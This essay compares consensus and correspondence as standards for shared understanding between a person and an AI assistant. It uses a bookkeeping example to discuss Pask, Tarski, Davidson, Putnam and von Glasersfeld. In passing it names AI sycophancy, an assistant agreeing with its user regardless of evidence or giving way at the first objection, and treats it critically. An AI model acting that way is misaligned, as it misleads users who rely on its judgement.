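# Consensus and correspondence as standards for shared understanding between people and AI

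## What it means for a person and an AI to share an understanding

A person and an AI system share an understanding when both mean the same thing by their words and each can explain the matter and work it out again from its grounds. People commonly judge such an understanding by whether the two parties agree or by whether what they agree on is true. For well over a century, philosophers have argued about how agreement and truth relate, mostly with human speakers in mind. The argument now matters in practice because people settle questions about their taxes or their health with AI assistants.

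Suppose a bookkeeper and an AI assistant are going through a firm's invoices on 10 April. They find no payment in the bank export (a file of transactions downloaded from the bank) for an invoice that a customer received on 1 March, and they agree that it is overdue. The case involves three claims. The first, that "overdue" means unpaid 30 days after receipt, is about the meaning of a word. The second, that the payment has not arrived, is a claim of fact. The third, that the firm should charge a late fee, is a norm, a claim about what somebody ought to do. The bookkeeper and the assistant are both wrong about the fact, because the firm has two bank accounts and the export left out the one the customer paid into on 20 March.

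### Two standards, and the difference between truth and a test of truth

An understanding meets the *correspondence standard* only if the world is as the parties take it to be, regardless of who agrees. It meets the *consensus standard* in its plain form if the parties agree on it, and in its conditional form if they would agree under stated conditions. The bookkeeper and the assistant's understanding of the payment fails the correspondence standard but meets the plain consensus standard. Whether it meets the conditional form depends on the conditions. If they had to look at every account the firm holds, they would stop agreeing within a minute.

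Both standards resemble philosophical theories of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* (1996) contrasts two of these. In the correspondence theory, objective features of the world make a proposition true. In the coherence theory, a proposition is true when it fits with some specified set of other propositions, typically ones that people believe. Coherence theorists require a stronger relation than consistency, such as entailment by the set or mutual explanatory support, because two propositions can each be consistent with the same set and still contradict each other. Coherence matters to the consensus standard because two people who reach agreement by talking are, in effect, fitting their beliefs together.

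A *definition* of truth states what truth is, while a *criterion* of truth is a test by which we judge that something is true. In the invoice example, payment means that the money has reached the firm. The firm tests for payment by checking the export, which is usually reliable. But a line in the export is only evidence of payment, so when the export does not match what the firm has received, the export needs correcting.

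Philosophers have nonetheless drawn this kind of inference about truth. In 1939 Brand Blanshard argued that coherence with our beliefs is the test of truth. He reasoned that if truth consisted in correspondence to the facts, coherence could not be the test, since nothing guarantees that a perfectly coherent set of beliefs matches reality. He concluded that truth itself must consist in coherence. Nicholas Rescher, who published his own coherence theory in 1973, replied that the argument works only if "test" means an infallible test. If coherence is a good but fallible test, we should expect some coherent beliefs to be false, and their existence doesn't stop coherence from being a test of correspondence.

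The logical positivists Carl Hempel and Otto Neurath argued for the coherence theory of truth in a different way. They thought that nobody can get outside their own beliefs to compare them with the facts, so we can only know that a proposition coheres with other beliefs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it does not follow that truth is coherence, because a proposition might correspond to reality even if we could never know that it did. They too drew a conclusion about what truth is from a point about how we can test for it.

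Someone can therefore consistently define truth as correspondence and still use agreement as a test of it. Most people who ask a colleague to check a sum do this. The stronger thesis, that truth consists in the right sort of agreement, needs its own argument, and anyone who defends consensus should say whether they are defending that thesis or only the use of agreement as a test.

### True, false and apparent agreement

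If the export had covered both accounts and the payment really had been missing, the bookkeeper and the assistant would have a true shared understanding. They would mean the same thing by "overdue", each could explain how they reached the conclusion, and they would be right. The actual case is one of *false agreement*, because they still mean the same thing and can each explain why they accept the conclusion, but the conclusion is wrong.

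*Apparent agreement* is a different problem, in which both parties accept the same sentence but mean different things by it. Suppose the bookkeeper counts the 30 days from receipt and the assistant counts them from the date printed on the invoice. If the printed date is 27 February, both periods have ended by 10 April, so both accept "this invoice is overdue" and nothing in the exchange reveals the difference. They will disagree later, when an invoice takes a week to arrive and only the assistant's 30 days have run out.

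Apparent agreement and false agreement call for different remedies. Further discussion of the right kind can correct apparent agreement, because the parties differ and either of them can point out the difference. False agreement may persist however much they talk, since they have no difference to find. An AI may also say "yes" because of *sycophancy*, its tendency to agree with or validate its user regardless of the evidence.

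### Pask's conversation theory

Gordon Pask (1928–1996) gave the most detailed account of what the right kind of talk would be. He was an English cyberneticist, a student of feedback and control in machines and living things. He built teaching machines from the 1950s on, and that work led him to conversation theory, a theory of how two participants come to understand a topic together and how an onlooker could tell that they had.

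In *Conversation Theory*, Pask (1976) argues that psychologists learn very little about what a subject is consciously doing by isolating the subject and recording responses to stimuli, and that they learn even less as the isolation improves. They learn far more by getting the subject to discuss a problem while working on it, although this causes some interference. Pask therefore concludes that the basic unit of observation in the psychology of learning is a conversation. An observer outside the conversation watches a learner talk with a second participant, who may be a human interviewer or a suitably programmed machine.

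What the observer should look for depends on what a concept is. For Pask, a concept is a procedure, something like a program that a brain or another processor holds in a stable form and can run. Running it brings about or satisfies some relation, which Pask calls a topic. On this view, the bookkeeper's concept of an overdue invoice is whatever the bookkeeper does to sort overdue invoices from the rest. A memory is a second procedure, which keeps rebuilding the concept so that it lasts.

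A right answer is therefore weak evidence of understanding. If the bookkeeper puts one invoice in the correct pile, an observer cannot tell which procedure the bookkeeper used, or whether the bookkeeper guessed. An *explanation* is better evidence because it shows the procedure, either in words or in a working model. Pask often preferred the model. Students in his laboratory built theirs in a "modelling facility", an apparatus that ran the model and showed whether the result satisfied the relation in question.

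A learner can memorise an explanation, so Pask also asks for a derivation, which justifies the explanation by showing how the topic follows from other topics. In this example, the learner would have to show why the period is 30 days and why it runs from receipt. "Understanding" is a technical term in the theory and requires both the explanation and the derivation. In *teachback*, the test built on this requirement, the learner explains the topic back to the teacher and shows how to derive it.

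In *And he was magic*, Ranulph Glanville (2001), a cybernetician who knew Pask well, describes the exchange turn by turn. The first participant has an understanding and presents it, for instance in speech. The second cannot receive that understanding directly, so they build their own from the presentation and present it back. The first then builds an understanding of what came back and compares it with the original. If the two match, the first participant may assume that the second has an equivalent understanding. If they don't, the pair repeat the exchange or agree to disagree. The second participant must use different words from the original, because repeating the same words would show only imitation.

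Two participants can only assume that their concepts match, because neither ever sees the other's. Glanville compares each participant to a black box, a system whose inside nobody can inspect and which an observer can describe only from its behaviour. People are always in this position with each other. An observer can see the participants exchange explanations and derivations until both accept that these match. Pask calls this observable event "agreement over an understanding". It covers the explanations and derivations as well as the sentence under discussion, so it can reveal differences that a nod would miss.

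In ordinary conversation, speakers of the same language mostly skip this full loop, and they would get nowhere if they confirmed every utterance. Glanville notes that these short cuts sometimes leave everyone thinking everyone else knows what is going on when they do not. This produces apparent agreement, which the full loop can correct. With the 27 February invoice, one request to explain the count back in other words would probably have been enough.

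### Agreement as coherence

Pask was open that his test measures agreement. His 1980 conference paper, *The Limits of Togetherness*, distinguishes communication from conversation by what people value in each. We value communication for its veridicality, meaning the accuracy of what arrives, and conversation for the agreement it leads to. In the invoice case, the bank's export of data to the firm is communication, and it matters only whether the data are complete and correct. The talk between the bookkeeper and the assistant is conversation. The mistake entered through the export, but Pask would judge the conversation that followed by whether it led to agreement.

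He borrowed from Rescher's coherence theory to model agreement. Rescher begins with a collection of propositions that we have some reason to accept but that may contradict each other. He wants to accept as much of the collection as possible without contradiction.

For an illustration, change the invoice case slightly and suppose that the firm also has an email in which the customer reports paying on 20 March. The file now supports four propositions:

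- *p*: the customer received the invoice on 1 March.
- *q*: an invoice is overdue if, and only if, it is unpaid 30 days after receipt.
- *r*: no payment had arrived by 31 March.
- *s*: the payment arrived on 20 March.

Since *r* and *s* contradict each other, the four propositions cannot all be true. Removing as little as possible leaves either {*p*, *q*, *r*} or {*p*, *q*, *s*}. Rescher calls these maximally consistent subsets, because putting the missing proposition back into either one would produce a contradiction. A cautious rule is to accept only what follows from every such subset. Under that rule, the bookkeeper accepts the deadline of 31 March and leaves open whether the invoice is overdue. A generous rule is to accept whatever follows from at least one subset, which would mean accepting both that the invoice is overdue and that it is not. Rescher recommends a middle course, in which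 the subsets are ranked by a preference that aims at truth, regardless of what anyone would like to be the case, and conclusions are drawn only from those that rank well.

A bookkeeper who trusts bank records over customers' emails will keep {*p*, *q*, *r*} and conclude that the invoice is overdue. This preference is sensible, but here it leads the bookkeeper to keep the false proposition and reject the true one. As Pask remarks, the preference comes from outside logic, and so does the decision about what counts as a datum.

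Bertrand Russell raised a similar objection to coherence theories in 1907, pointing out that even a wild falsehood coheres with some set of propositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example that Jane Austen was hanged for murder. Coherence theorists answer that only sets people believe count, and nobody believes the set that includes Austen's hanging. This answer works less well for the invoice, because two parties do believe that the payment is missing. To call them wrong, a coherence theorist has to bring in a wider set that includes what the customer and the bank believe.

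Pask used the machinery for a different purpose. He wrote that his concern was psychological and epistemological, and had little bearing on absolute truth. He imagines freezing both participants for an instant, writing out all of each one's beliefs and hypotheses as a list of propositions, and combining the two lists. How well the combined list coheres is an index of what he calls *syntactic agreement*. A new question usually lowers coherence because it adds a candidate proposition that nobody has yet reconciled with the rest, and an understanding restores coherence.

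Pask saw that coherence was not enough, because a perfectly coherent list might belong to "a dreamer or a solipsist". He therefore added *semantic agreement*, in which the participants each build a model, run it, and agree that the results are the same or close enough. When they have both syntactic and semantic agreement on a topic, it has the same meaning for both of them.

The semantic part does include a little correspondence, because the participants cannot make a model work just by agreeing that it does. But the model only has to work inside the particular world in which they run it, and Pask grants that this may be a very bizarre world. If the subject matter is a refuted theory, a "correct" model is one that is correct by that theory. People can reach agreement, he writes, on "irrational, or empirically refuted, propositions". He thought such agreement still had a point, since the parties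 have at least shown that their procedures do the same thing. This is much more than a vague accord, but it falls short of the correspondence standard.

### Who can take part

Pask also put conditions on the participants, the first being that they stay distinct. In the 1980 paper he warned that too much "togetherness" turns them into doubles of each other, with nothing to discuss. His earlier book has a formal counterpart to this idea, in which he models a shared meaning as an analogy like the one between light and sound. Colour corresponds to pitch, intensity corresponds to loudness, and one wave equation covers both. The analogy needs the difference between optics and acoustics as much as it needs the shared equation, because without the difference there would be only one topic and nothing to compare.

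Pask defines a participant as an organised, self-maintaining system of beliefs and procedures, whatever it runs on. One brain can hold two participants, as when a student working alone alternates between teacher and learner, and one participant can be spread over several brains. By this definition, two copies of the same assistant that give the bookkeeper the same answer may well count as one participant. An assistant that has adopted the bookkeeper's wording and assumptions is also moving towards being the same participant as the bookkeeper. Glanville notes that people readily find meaning in devices that only mirror what they say, such as Eliza, a 1960s program that turned its users' statements into questions.

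The second condition is that disagreement must be possible. Pask held that one cannot disagree with an ordinary machine, only call it broken. If a pocket calculator gives the wrong total, the bookkeeper assumes it is faulty, not that it has a different view. Agreement with such a machine is also empty, because the machine has no position to agree with.

Pask still allowed conversation *through* machines, with people at either end, and in principle conversation with populations of machines. MusiColour, a light show that he and Robin McKinnon-Wood took round British night clubs, built a model of the musicians' playing and used it to drive the lights. When its patterns had stayed the same for too long, it altered the model. The lights then no longer suited the music, and the musicians changed how they played. Glanville, who concedes that the records are poor and that the machine is partly a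 legend, thinks of this as improvisation between equals. But MusiColour could not explain or derive anything, so by the strict test it interacted with the musicians without there being any understanding to agree over.

Unlike MusiColour, a present-day AI assistant can explain a procedure, derive it from contract terms, and tell the bookkeeper that a count is off by a day. That seems enough to meet the second condition, provided the assistant holds its position when the evidence supports it. An assistant that gives way at the first objection fails in the opposite way to the calculator, because no disagreement with it can develop.

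### Teachback on the invoice

Suppose the bookkeeper and the assistant now try to reach a shared understanding properly. The assistant first explains how it reached its verdict. It took the date of receipt, 1 March, added 30 days, and searched the export for a payment from this customer up to 31 March. It found none, so it marked the invoice overdue.

The bookkeeper explains this back by working through a different invoice, which a customer received on 5 March and paid on 2 April. The deadline was 4 April, so the invoice was never overdue, but it would have been if they had counted from its printed date of 1 March. The assistant confirms that its own procedure gives the same result. This rules out the possibility that they only appeared to agree on the starting date.

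The next step is derivation. The payment term is counted from receipt because the firm's contract with its customers sets it that way. The assistant infers that no payment came because the export has no matching line. The bookkeeper reaches the same conclusion by taking the customer's opening balance, adding the invoices sent, subtracting the payments received, and finding that the amount still owed equals this invoice. A late fee applies because the contract provides for one and the firm charges other late payers. The two then switch roles, and the assistant explains and derives the bookkeeper's balance method.

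The person and the AI meet every criterion. Each has explained the procedure in different terms and derived it from its grounds, their beliefs cohere, and their procedures give the same results on this invoice and on the test case. By Pask's criteria, "overdue" has the same meaning for both, and an observer could record an agreement over an understanding, even though the customer's money has been in the other account since 20 March.

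The bookkeeper's second check looked independent, but the figure for payments received came from the same export. Teachback might still have exposed the mistake, because it makes the parties say what they are relying on. A bookkeeper who hears "there is no matching line in the export" may think to ask which accounts the export covers. But that would depend on luck or professional habit, since the test doesn't require the question and two parties who both assume the export is complete have no disagreement to prompt it.

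## The correspondence view that agreement must answer to the world

On the correspondence view, the bookkeeper and the assistant were wrong about the invoice because they took the payment to be missing when it was in the firm's second account. No amount of explaining and deriving could change that. Most philosophers of the past found this idea of truth too obvious to argue for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* recounts that Descartes wrote that he had never doubted it. Kant and William James also granted that truth means agreement with an object or with reality, though their wider views might have led them to a different theory. In a 2009 survey of philosophers at 99 leading departments, 50.8% accepted or leaned towards a correspondence theory, while 6.9% chose an epistemic theory, one that defines truth in terms of what people believe or can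 justify.

But the fact that a theory seems obvious is poor support for it. Rival theories have forced defenders of the correspondence view to explain what correspondence is and why agreement cannot replace it.

### From Aristotle's formula to Tarski's schema

According to Aristotle's *Metaphysics*, a statement is true if it affirms something that is so or denies something that is not so, and false if it does the reverse. This definition does not specify which part of the world makes a particular statement true.

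Plato had already given an answer for simple sentences. "Theaetetus sits" joins a name to a verb, and it is true if the man named is sitting. Plato used this analysis to solve the puzzle of how anyone can judge falsely, since judging what is not seems to be judging nothing at all. The same puzzle arises for the invoice, because there is no missing payment for the bookkeeper and the assistant to agree about. On Plato's analysis, they agree about a real invoice and wrongly describe it as unpaid.

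Bertrand Russell and G. E. Moore gave the theory its modern form early in the 20th century. In Russell's 1912 version, a belief is true when there is a corresponding fact and false when there is none. This covers sentences more complex than a name joined to a verb, such as "if the customer has paid, no fee is due". Many versions add that a true belief and its fact share a structure, with matching parts in matching places. "The customer paid the firm" and "the firm paid the customer" have the same parts in a different order, so they correspond to different facts.

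The logician Alfred Tarski thought that none of these formulations was precise enough, although he had the fewest complaints about Aristotle's. Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, therefore set a condition that any definition of truth must meet. It must imply every sentence of the form

*X* is true if, and only if, *p*,

where *p* stands for a sentence and *X* for a name of that sentence. The standard example is that "snow is white" is true if, and only if, snow is white. This is less trivial than it looks. The left side mentions an English sentence, while the right side uses that sentence to talk about snow. Tarski showed how to construct definitions that meet the condition for languages with an exactly specified structure. He began with what names refer to and which objects satisfy which predicates, and worked up to whole sentences.

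The schema by itself is neutral between theories of truth. It implies only that anyone who asserts that snow is white must be ready to assert that "snow is white" is true, and it doesn't determine when anyone is entitled to assert either. Tarski held that realists and idealists could both accept it. A coherence theorist can accept it too, and add that the sentence is true because it fits with other beliefs. People also seem to accept the schema more readily than the slogan that truth is agreement with reality. Tarski reports that in one group only 15% agreed that "true" meant "agreeing with reality" to them, while 90% agreed that "it is snowing" is true if and only if it is snowing.

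### Why agreement is not enough

Neutral as it is, the schema makes trouble for anyone who identifies truth with agreement:

1. By the schema, "the payment has not arrived" is true if, and only if, the payment has not arrived.
2. Suppose that truth is agreement. Then "the payment has not arrived" is true if, and only if, the bookkeeper and the assistant agree that it has not.
3. It follows that the payment has not arrived if, and only if, they agree that it has not.

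The conclusion is absurd, since two parties cannot empty a bank account by agreeing about it. Colin McGinn made an argument of this form against the coherence theory in 2002, using the example of snow falling from the sky. Coherence theorists reply that "if, and only if" does not mean "because", and that they never accepted that falling snow makes the sentence true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this reply plausible, and it may answer the objection that their theory lets beliefs control the weather. But the belief and the snow would still have to occur together in every case, and in the invoice case the belief and the payment plainly don't.

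A larger group would help here, because the customer and the bank both know about the payment. But a group of any size can be wrong together, for instance when all its members rely on the same record. There may also be truths that no group could ever agree on. Jane Austen presumably wrote some definite number of sentences on 17 November 1807, and nobody will ever have beliefs that settle the number. A coherence theorist can fairly object that this example assumes the point in dispute, that a proposition can be true without fitting anyone's beliefs. But the theorist must then deny that any particular answer about Austen's sentences is true.

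A better option for defenders of consensus is to identify truth with the agreement that people *would* reach under good enough conditions. The argument above does not refute this view, because much depends on what those conditions are.

Another reason to care about truth as well as agreement is that actions based on false beliefs can fail. Suppose bookkeepers at two firms have the same conversation with the same assistant over identical exports, and each pair agrees that a customer has not paid. At the first firm this is true, but at the second the money is in an account that the export left out. Both firms send a demand with a late fee. The first customer pays, and the second sends back proof of payment and a complaint. Agreement cannot explain the different results, because it was equally complete at both firms. The demand worked at only the first firm because only that bookkeeper and assistant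 had a true belief about the payment.

A single success is weak evidence of truth, since a careless customer might pay twice. The argument depends only on the claim that people who act on true beliefs tend to get what they want more often. Agreement also explains some successes. If the bookkeeper and the assistant both count the 30 days from receipt, their letters to customers will not contradict each other. But each still has to be right about how the other counts.

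### Davidson's triangulation

Under both arguments, people could first come to understand each other and only afterwards ask whether they are right. The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) argued that understanding cannot come first.

Davidson began with an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language. As Glanzberg (2018) explains in *The Concept of Truth*, the interpreter can observe which sentences the speaker holds true and in what circumstances. But whether the speaker accepts a sentence depends on both what the speaker believes and what the words mean, and the interpreter knows neither. Suppose Kurt says "Es regnet" while it is raining around him. This is evidence that the sentence means that it is raining only if Kurt is right about the weather. Davidson therefore proposed the *principle of charity*, which is to interpret speakers so that as many of their beliefs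 as possible come out true. He later divided it into two principles, as Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas describe in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*. Under the principle of correspondence, the interpreter treats the speaker's beliefs as largely true, and under the principle of coherence, as largely rational.

Verheggen (2018), in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*, presents *triangulation* as a second step in Davidson's argument that the world helps to fix what we mean. In his 1996 talk *Externalisms*, Davidson develops the idea from the case of a single animal that reacts to cows. An onlooker cannot tell from the animal's reactions alone that they concern cows, because every reaction has a long chain of causes, from the big bang to the stimulation of nerve endings. Nor can the onlooker say that the animal ever makes a mistake, because if it reacts to a fake cow as it does to a real one,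 it may just be disposed to react to both.

When a second animal reacts to the same things, the cause the two have in common is the cow, since they do not share nerve endings or the light that reaches their eyes. Their reactions can also differ, as when one says "cow" in front of a fake and the other does not. This difference makes the idea of error possible but does not yet supply it. Sunflowers all turn towards the sun, but none is following a rule that it could get wrong. The two creatures must also notice each other's reactions, connect them with the cows they both see, and be able to talk to each other. Davidson regards this triangle of two creatures and a shared object as necessary for thought, but he doubts that anyone can say exactly how the idea of error then arises.

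A speaker who has the idea can tell the difference between following the crowd and being right. One sign of this is that the speaker will change their mind because a new view fits further observations better, whatever other people think. If Davidson is right, two parties who mean anything by "the payment has not arrived" already understand that it could be false even if both say it. Davidson also leaves them less freedom than Pask, who let participants run their models in a world as bizarre as they liked. Davidson thinks people first learn words from things that they and their teachers can both perceive, and so cannot be generally mistaken about those things.

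The argument allows for the false agreement about the invoice. The bookkeeper and the assistant can be wrong about a particular payment because they are right about a great deal else, including what invoices are and when this one arrived. It is less clear whether the argument covers the assistant at all. An assistant may have learned the word "payment" mostly from text written by people who had made and received payments, without ever watching anyone react to one. If this second-hand contact is not enough, then by Davidson's standard the assistant means nothing by the word, and the two have no shared understanding to assess.

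Davidson gives correspondence theorists only limited support. In 1969 he described Tarski's approach as a correspondence theory because it makes the truth of sentences depend on relations between words and objects, but he later called this description a mistake. Because an interpreter has evidence only about whole sentences, he came to see the reference of single words as a device in the interpreter's theory, with no facts about reference beyond that role. For a time he called his own view a coherence theory, although Brons (2016), in *Putnam and Davidson on Coherence, Truth, and Justification*, thinks it is better understood as a theory of justification. Triangulation therefore supports the correspondence standard without supporting any theory of what correspondence is. Even that support depends on Davidson's assumption that nothing fixes meaning beyond what an interpreter could find out.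 Glanzberg points out that other theorists of meaning do not accept this assumption.

### Comparing beliefs with facts

The most influential objection to the correspondence theory is probably that nobody can step outside their own beliefs to compare them with the facts. Hempel and Neurath used this to argue for coherence, and radical constructivists use it to argue that knowledge need not match reality at all. In its strongest version, the objection is that the theory makes knowledge impossible. Knowledge requires truth, which the theory defines as correspondence, so to know anything we would have to know that our belief corresponds to reality, and this would require the comparison that nobody can make.

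The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds two gaps in this reasoning. First, on standard definitions, knowing that the payment arrived requires that it did arrive and that one is justified in believing so, but not that one knows this belief is true. Second, people can know that a belief is true without knowing that it has whatever property truth turns out to be. For example, people knew that the Nile contained water long before anyone knew that water is H₂O. Similarly, a bookkeeper who finds a line for 20 March in the second account's statement can learn that the customer paid without comparing a belief with a bare fact.

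This reply depends entirely on distinguishing the definition of truth from the test for it. The bank statement is only a test of whether the customer paid and could be wrong, so the correspondence theorist must accept fallible tests. Coherence theorists face a similar difficulty, since checking that a new belief fits with everything else one believes is hardly easier.

### Whether facts add anything to truths

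Another objection is that "fact" only restates "truth". Calling it a fact that the payment arrived seems to add nothing to calling it true that the payment arrived. P. F. Strawson and W. V. Quine both suspected that philosophers had invented facts to give true sentences something to correspond to. The distinction between definition and criterion does not answer this objection, because the objection is to the definition itself.

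Claims about what is absent make the problem worse. Rasmussen (2018), in *Truth, correspondence theory of*, gives the example that there are no hobbits. It is hard to see what in reality this could correspond to, and the same is true of "The payment has not arrived." Russell felt compelled to accept negative facts. David Armstrong proposed a single extra fact about all the positive facts, namely that there are no others. The claim about the payment would then be true if certain other payments had reached the firm and there were no others. This fits the invoice case rather well, because every line in the export was accurate, but the bookkeeper and the assistant wrongly assumed the export was complete.

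Davidson took the objection further by arguing that all true sentences correspond to the same fact. One such sentence, *S*, is "the payment arrived on 20 March".

1. *S* corresponds to the fact that the payment arrived on 20 March.
2. "The payment arrived on 20 March" is logically equivalent to "the *x* such that *x* is Diogenes and the payment arrived on 20 March is the *x* such that *x* is Diogenes". So *S* corresponds to the fact that this longer sentence expresses.
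3. Snow is white, so "the *x* such that *x* is Diogenes and snow is white" also picks out Diogenes. We can therefore put this description in place of the first one in the longer sentence.
4. The result is logically equivalent to "snow is white". So *S* corresponds to the fact that snow is white.

Any other truth could replace the one about snow, so correspondence to a particular fact would mean nothing. But the argument assumes that logically equivalent sentences always express the same fact, and that we can swap long descriptions like these as freely as two names for the same person. A correspondence theorist has little reason to grant either assumption.

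Some correspondence theorists avoid the dispute by defining truth without appeal to facts. Using Tarski's methods, they say that "this invoice is paid" is true if the object that "this invoice" refers to satisfies the predicate "is paid". Truth still depends on a relation to the world, but the relation is between words and things. Hartry Field argued in 1972 that such a theory also needs to explain what makes a word refer to one thing and not another.

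### Putnam's argument that too many correspondences fit

Suppose someone interprets "the firm's accounts" as "the accounts in the export". Then everything the bookkeeper and the assistant agreed about the payment is true. A correspondence theorist can reply that this is not what they meant, but must then explain what makes the interpretation wrong. Hilary Putnam argued in *Models and Reality* (1980) that explaining this is much harder than it seems.

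Putnam's argument uses *models*. A model of a theory is a collection of objects, together with an assignment of the theory's words to them, that makes every sentence of the theory true. By the Löwenheim-Skolem theorem, one theory can have models of very different sizes. The axioms of set theory imply that there are too many sets to number 1, 2, 3 and so on. Yet if the axioms have a model, they have one whose objects can be numbered this way. Putnam asks what could capture our notion of a set if the axioms cannot.

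The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* lists the assumptions that extend the argument to knowledge in general. Suppose that an ideal theory passes every conceivable test, is consistent, and can be written in first-order logic (the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not"). Suppose also that the world is infinite, as the theory implies. The theory then has a model with exactly as many objects as the world contains. We can then pair each object in the model with one in the world, and let every word apply to the partners of the things it applied to in the model. Under this interpretation, the whole theory is true of the world. There is therefore always some correspondence on which an ideal theory is true, whereas realists want to say that even an ideal theory might be false.

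Realists usually reply that causes rule out the wrong correspondences. "Account" refers to accounts because people who deal with accounts use the word, and an arbitrary pairing of words with things ignores that connection. Putnam answers that the realist has only added a causal theory of reference to the ideal theory, and that we can reinterpret the word "cause" like any other. Realists respond that the causal connection fixes what a word refers to whether or not anyone has a theory about it, and many of them accuse Putnam of begging the question. The distinction between definition and criterion cannot settle the dispute, because Putnam is attacking that distinction. If he is right, a theory that passed every possible test would have to be true.

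However, his argument does little to defend the agreement about the invoice, which would fail a test as soon as somebody opened the second account. It also doesn't favour the consensus standard, because teachback compares explanations and results, and two parties could match on all of these while their words referred to different things.

### Deflationism

Deflationists say that truth needs no theory. They take a claim such as "'snow is white' is true if, and only if, it corresponds to the fact that snow is white" and delete the part about correspondence and facts. This leaves an instance of Tarski's schema, which in their view covers everything there is to say about the truth of that sentence.

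They can still accept that the word "true" is useful. Tarski gives the example "The first sentence written by Plato is true". Nobody knows which sentence that was, so nobody can drop the word "true" and assert the sentence directly. Similarly, an auditor who can't repeat everything the assistant told the bookkeeper could still say that all of it is true.

Correspondence theorists answer that a collection of instances is not a theory. The schema has a placeholder where a sentence should go, so it makes no claim until somebody fills it in, whereas "a belief is true if, and only if, it corresponds to a fact" covers every belief. Deflationists reply that truth explains nothing, so it needs no general account.

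This reply bears on the argument from successful action, because a deflationist can explain why the first firm's demand worked by pointing out that the customer had not paid, without mentioning truth. The general claim that true beliefs help people succeed is then only a convenient summary of many such explanations. This may well be right about the word "true", but it does not support the consensus standard, because each explanation depends on whether the customer had paid rather than on who agreed.

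The correspondence standard can therefore survive even if the correspondence theory fails. It requires the instances of Tarski's schema and a world that does not change to suit the parties' beliefs, and most deflationists accept both. They would call the bookkeeper and the assistant wrong simply because the customer had paid. Separately, some philosophers who distrust theories of truth still think truth matters as a rule that speakers hold each other to.

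### What the view requires of the bookkeeper and the assistant

For the claim about the payment, the correspondence view requires only that the payment really be missing. The bookkeeper and the assistant cannot make the claim true by talking, and they can be wrong even if they reasoned well. They can still treat their agreement as evidence and drop the claim if the second account shows the money. It would also have been safer to agree on the more exact claim "There is no payment in this export", which was true, than on "the payment has not arrived".

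The correspondence view applies less easily to the claim that the firm should charge a late fee. To be true on this view, the claim would have to correspond to a fact about what the firm ought to do, and many philosophers doubt that such facts exist.

The correspondence view includes no method that would lead the bookkeeper to look for a second account. Tarski accepted that his definition provides no general criterion of truth and that nobody is likely to find one. He added that many concepts in mathematics and theoretical physics also lack such a criterion. A definition that covers payments, snow and Plato's first sentence could hardly include a procedure for checking each. People who want a test whose result neither party controls have to turn to the subject itself. A bookkeeper can ask the bank for a list of the firm's accounts, and a mathematician can run a proof through a proof checker.

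## Radical constructivism and knowledge that works without matching reality

Ernst von Glasersfeld (1917–2010) proposed that we stop requiring knowledge to match reality and ask only whether it works. Correspondence theorists answer the objection that nobody can compare beliefs with facts by separating what truth is from how people test for it, but he thought no answer to the objection worked. He had spent about fifteen years in Italy with Silvio Ceccato, who studied the mental operations behind concepts, and he drew heavily on Jean Piaget's research into how children build their ideas of objects, space and time. He named his position *radical constructivism* in 1974. He called constructivists "trivial" if they agreed that learners construct their own concepts but still expected those concepts to represent an independent world.

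If radical constructivism is right, the correspondence standard is useless to a person and an AI because they could never tell whether they had met it.

### The sceptical argument

Von Glasersfeld, in *An Introduction to Radical Constructivism*, traces this objection to the Greek sceptics. They took knowledge to be a true picture of the world apart from anyone's experience. But we meet things only in experience, so we can check a perception only against other perceptions and can never find out whether the picture is true.

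Sextus Empiricus used the example of an apple that seems smooth, scented, sweet and yellow. We can look again or take another bite, but that only gives us more perceptions, so we still cannot know whether the apple has those properties when nobody perceives it. Kant went further and held that space and time belong to our way of experiencing, so we cannot even be sure that reality contains a separate object where we experience an apple.

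Von Glasersfeld avoids the conclusion by dropping the premise that knowledge is a picture of the world. In *Knowing without Metaphysics* (1991), he writes that he has never denied that a world exists beyond experience. He says only that we cannot know it.

The argument works better against certainty than against more modest kinds of knowledge. Von Glasersfeld remarks in passing that anyone who appeals to probability has given up certainty. Correspondence theorists who accept fallible tests have already given it up, and for them another bite is evidence about the apple, though not proof. Von Glasersfeld's criticism of Karl Popper suggests how he would respond. Popper thought that science gets closer to the truth as scientists replace refuted conjectures with new ones. In *The Radical Constructivist View of Science*, von Glasersfeld (2001) objects that Popper could not say how anybody would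 tell that the new conjectures were closer.

### Keys, locks and viability

Von Glasersfeld thinks that philosophers have wrongly wanted knowledge to match reality, the way paint used to repair a wall must match the colour already there. He compares knowledge instead to a key that fits a lock. Keys of quite different shapes can open the same lock, so saying that a key fits describes only what the key can do and leaves open what the inside of the lock is like.

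He calls knowledge that fits *viable*, meaning that it stands up to experience and helps us predict events, bring them about or avoid them. He compares this with evolution, in which an environment eliminates organisms that cannot live in it but does not rank the survivors. Experience likewise eliminates ideas that fail, and it may leave any number that work. Someone who reaches a goal has found one way to it but does not learn how many others there are. *Why Constructivism Must be Radical* applies this to science, arguing that researchers may prefer one workable model to another because it is simpler or more elegant, but not because it is true.

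In this account, we encounter reality only where our constructions break down, and we can describe the breakdown only in the concepts we used to build them. Von Glasersfeld imagines a bricklayer who works only with bricks and finds that every door and window needs an arch above it. The bricklayer may think this is a law of the world, when it comes from building with bricks.

In the invoice case, the bookkeeper counts a payment as received only if it is in the export. This rule may have been viable for years, while every customer paid into the same account. By the correspondence standard, it gave a false result as soon as a customer paid into the second account on 20 March. But on 10 April nothing has yet gone wrong in the bookkeeper's experience, and the rule will remain viable until the customer objects to the late fee.

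### How other people raise viability

*Knowing without Metaphysics* gives the example of arranging to meet a friend when it snows heavily the night before. You know from experience that the longer of two roads is quicker in snow, so you predict that your friend will take it. If your friend does, and confirms that the snow was the reason, your reasoning gains support that your own driving could not give it. Von Glasersfeld later called this added support a second level of viability. He considers it the only objectivity we can have, but prefers to call it "intersubjectivity".

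In von Glasersfeld's example, you predict what a friend will do and why, and the prediction could fail. This is a better test than simple agreement, but the bookkeeper's false belief passes it too. The bookkeeper predicts that the assistant will search the export, find no payment and mark the invoice overdue, and the assistant does so for the predicted reason. The friend's choice of road is informative because the friend has driven in snow on other days, whereas the assistant has only searched the same file. Von Glasersfeld's description of corroboration doesn't require the other party to have separate experience, although his example depends on it.

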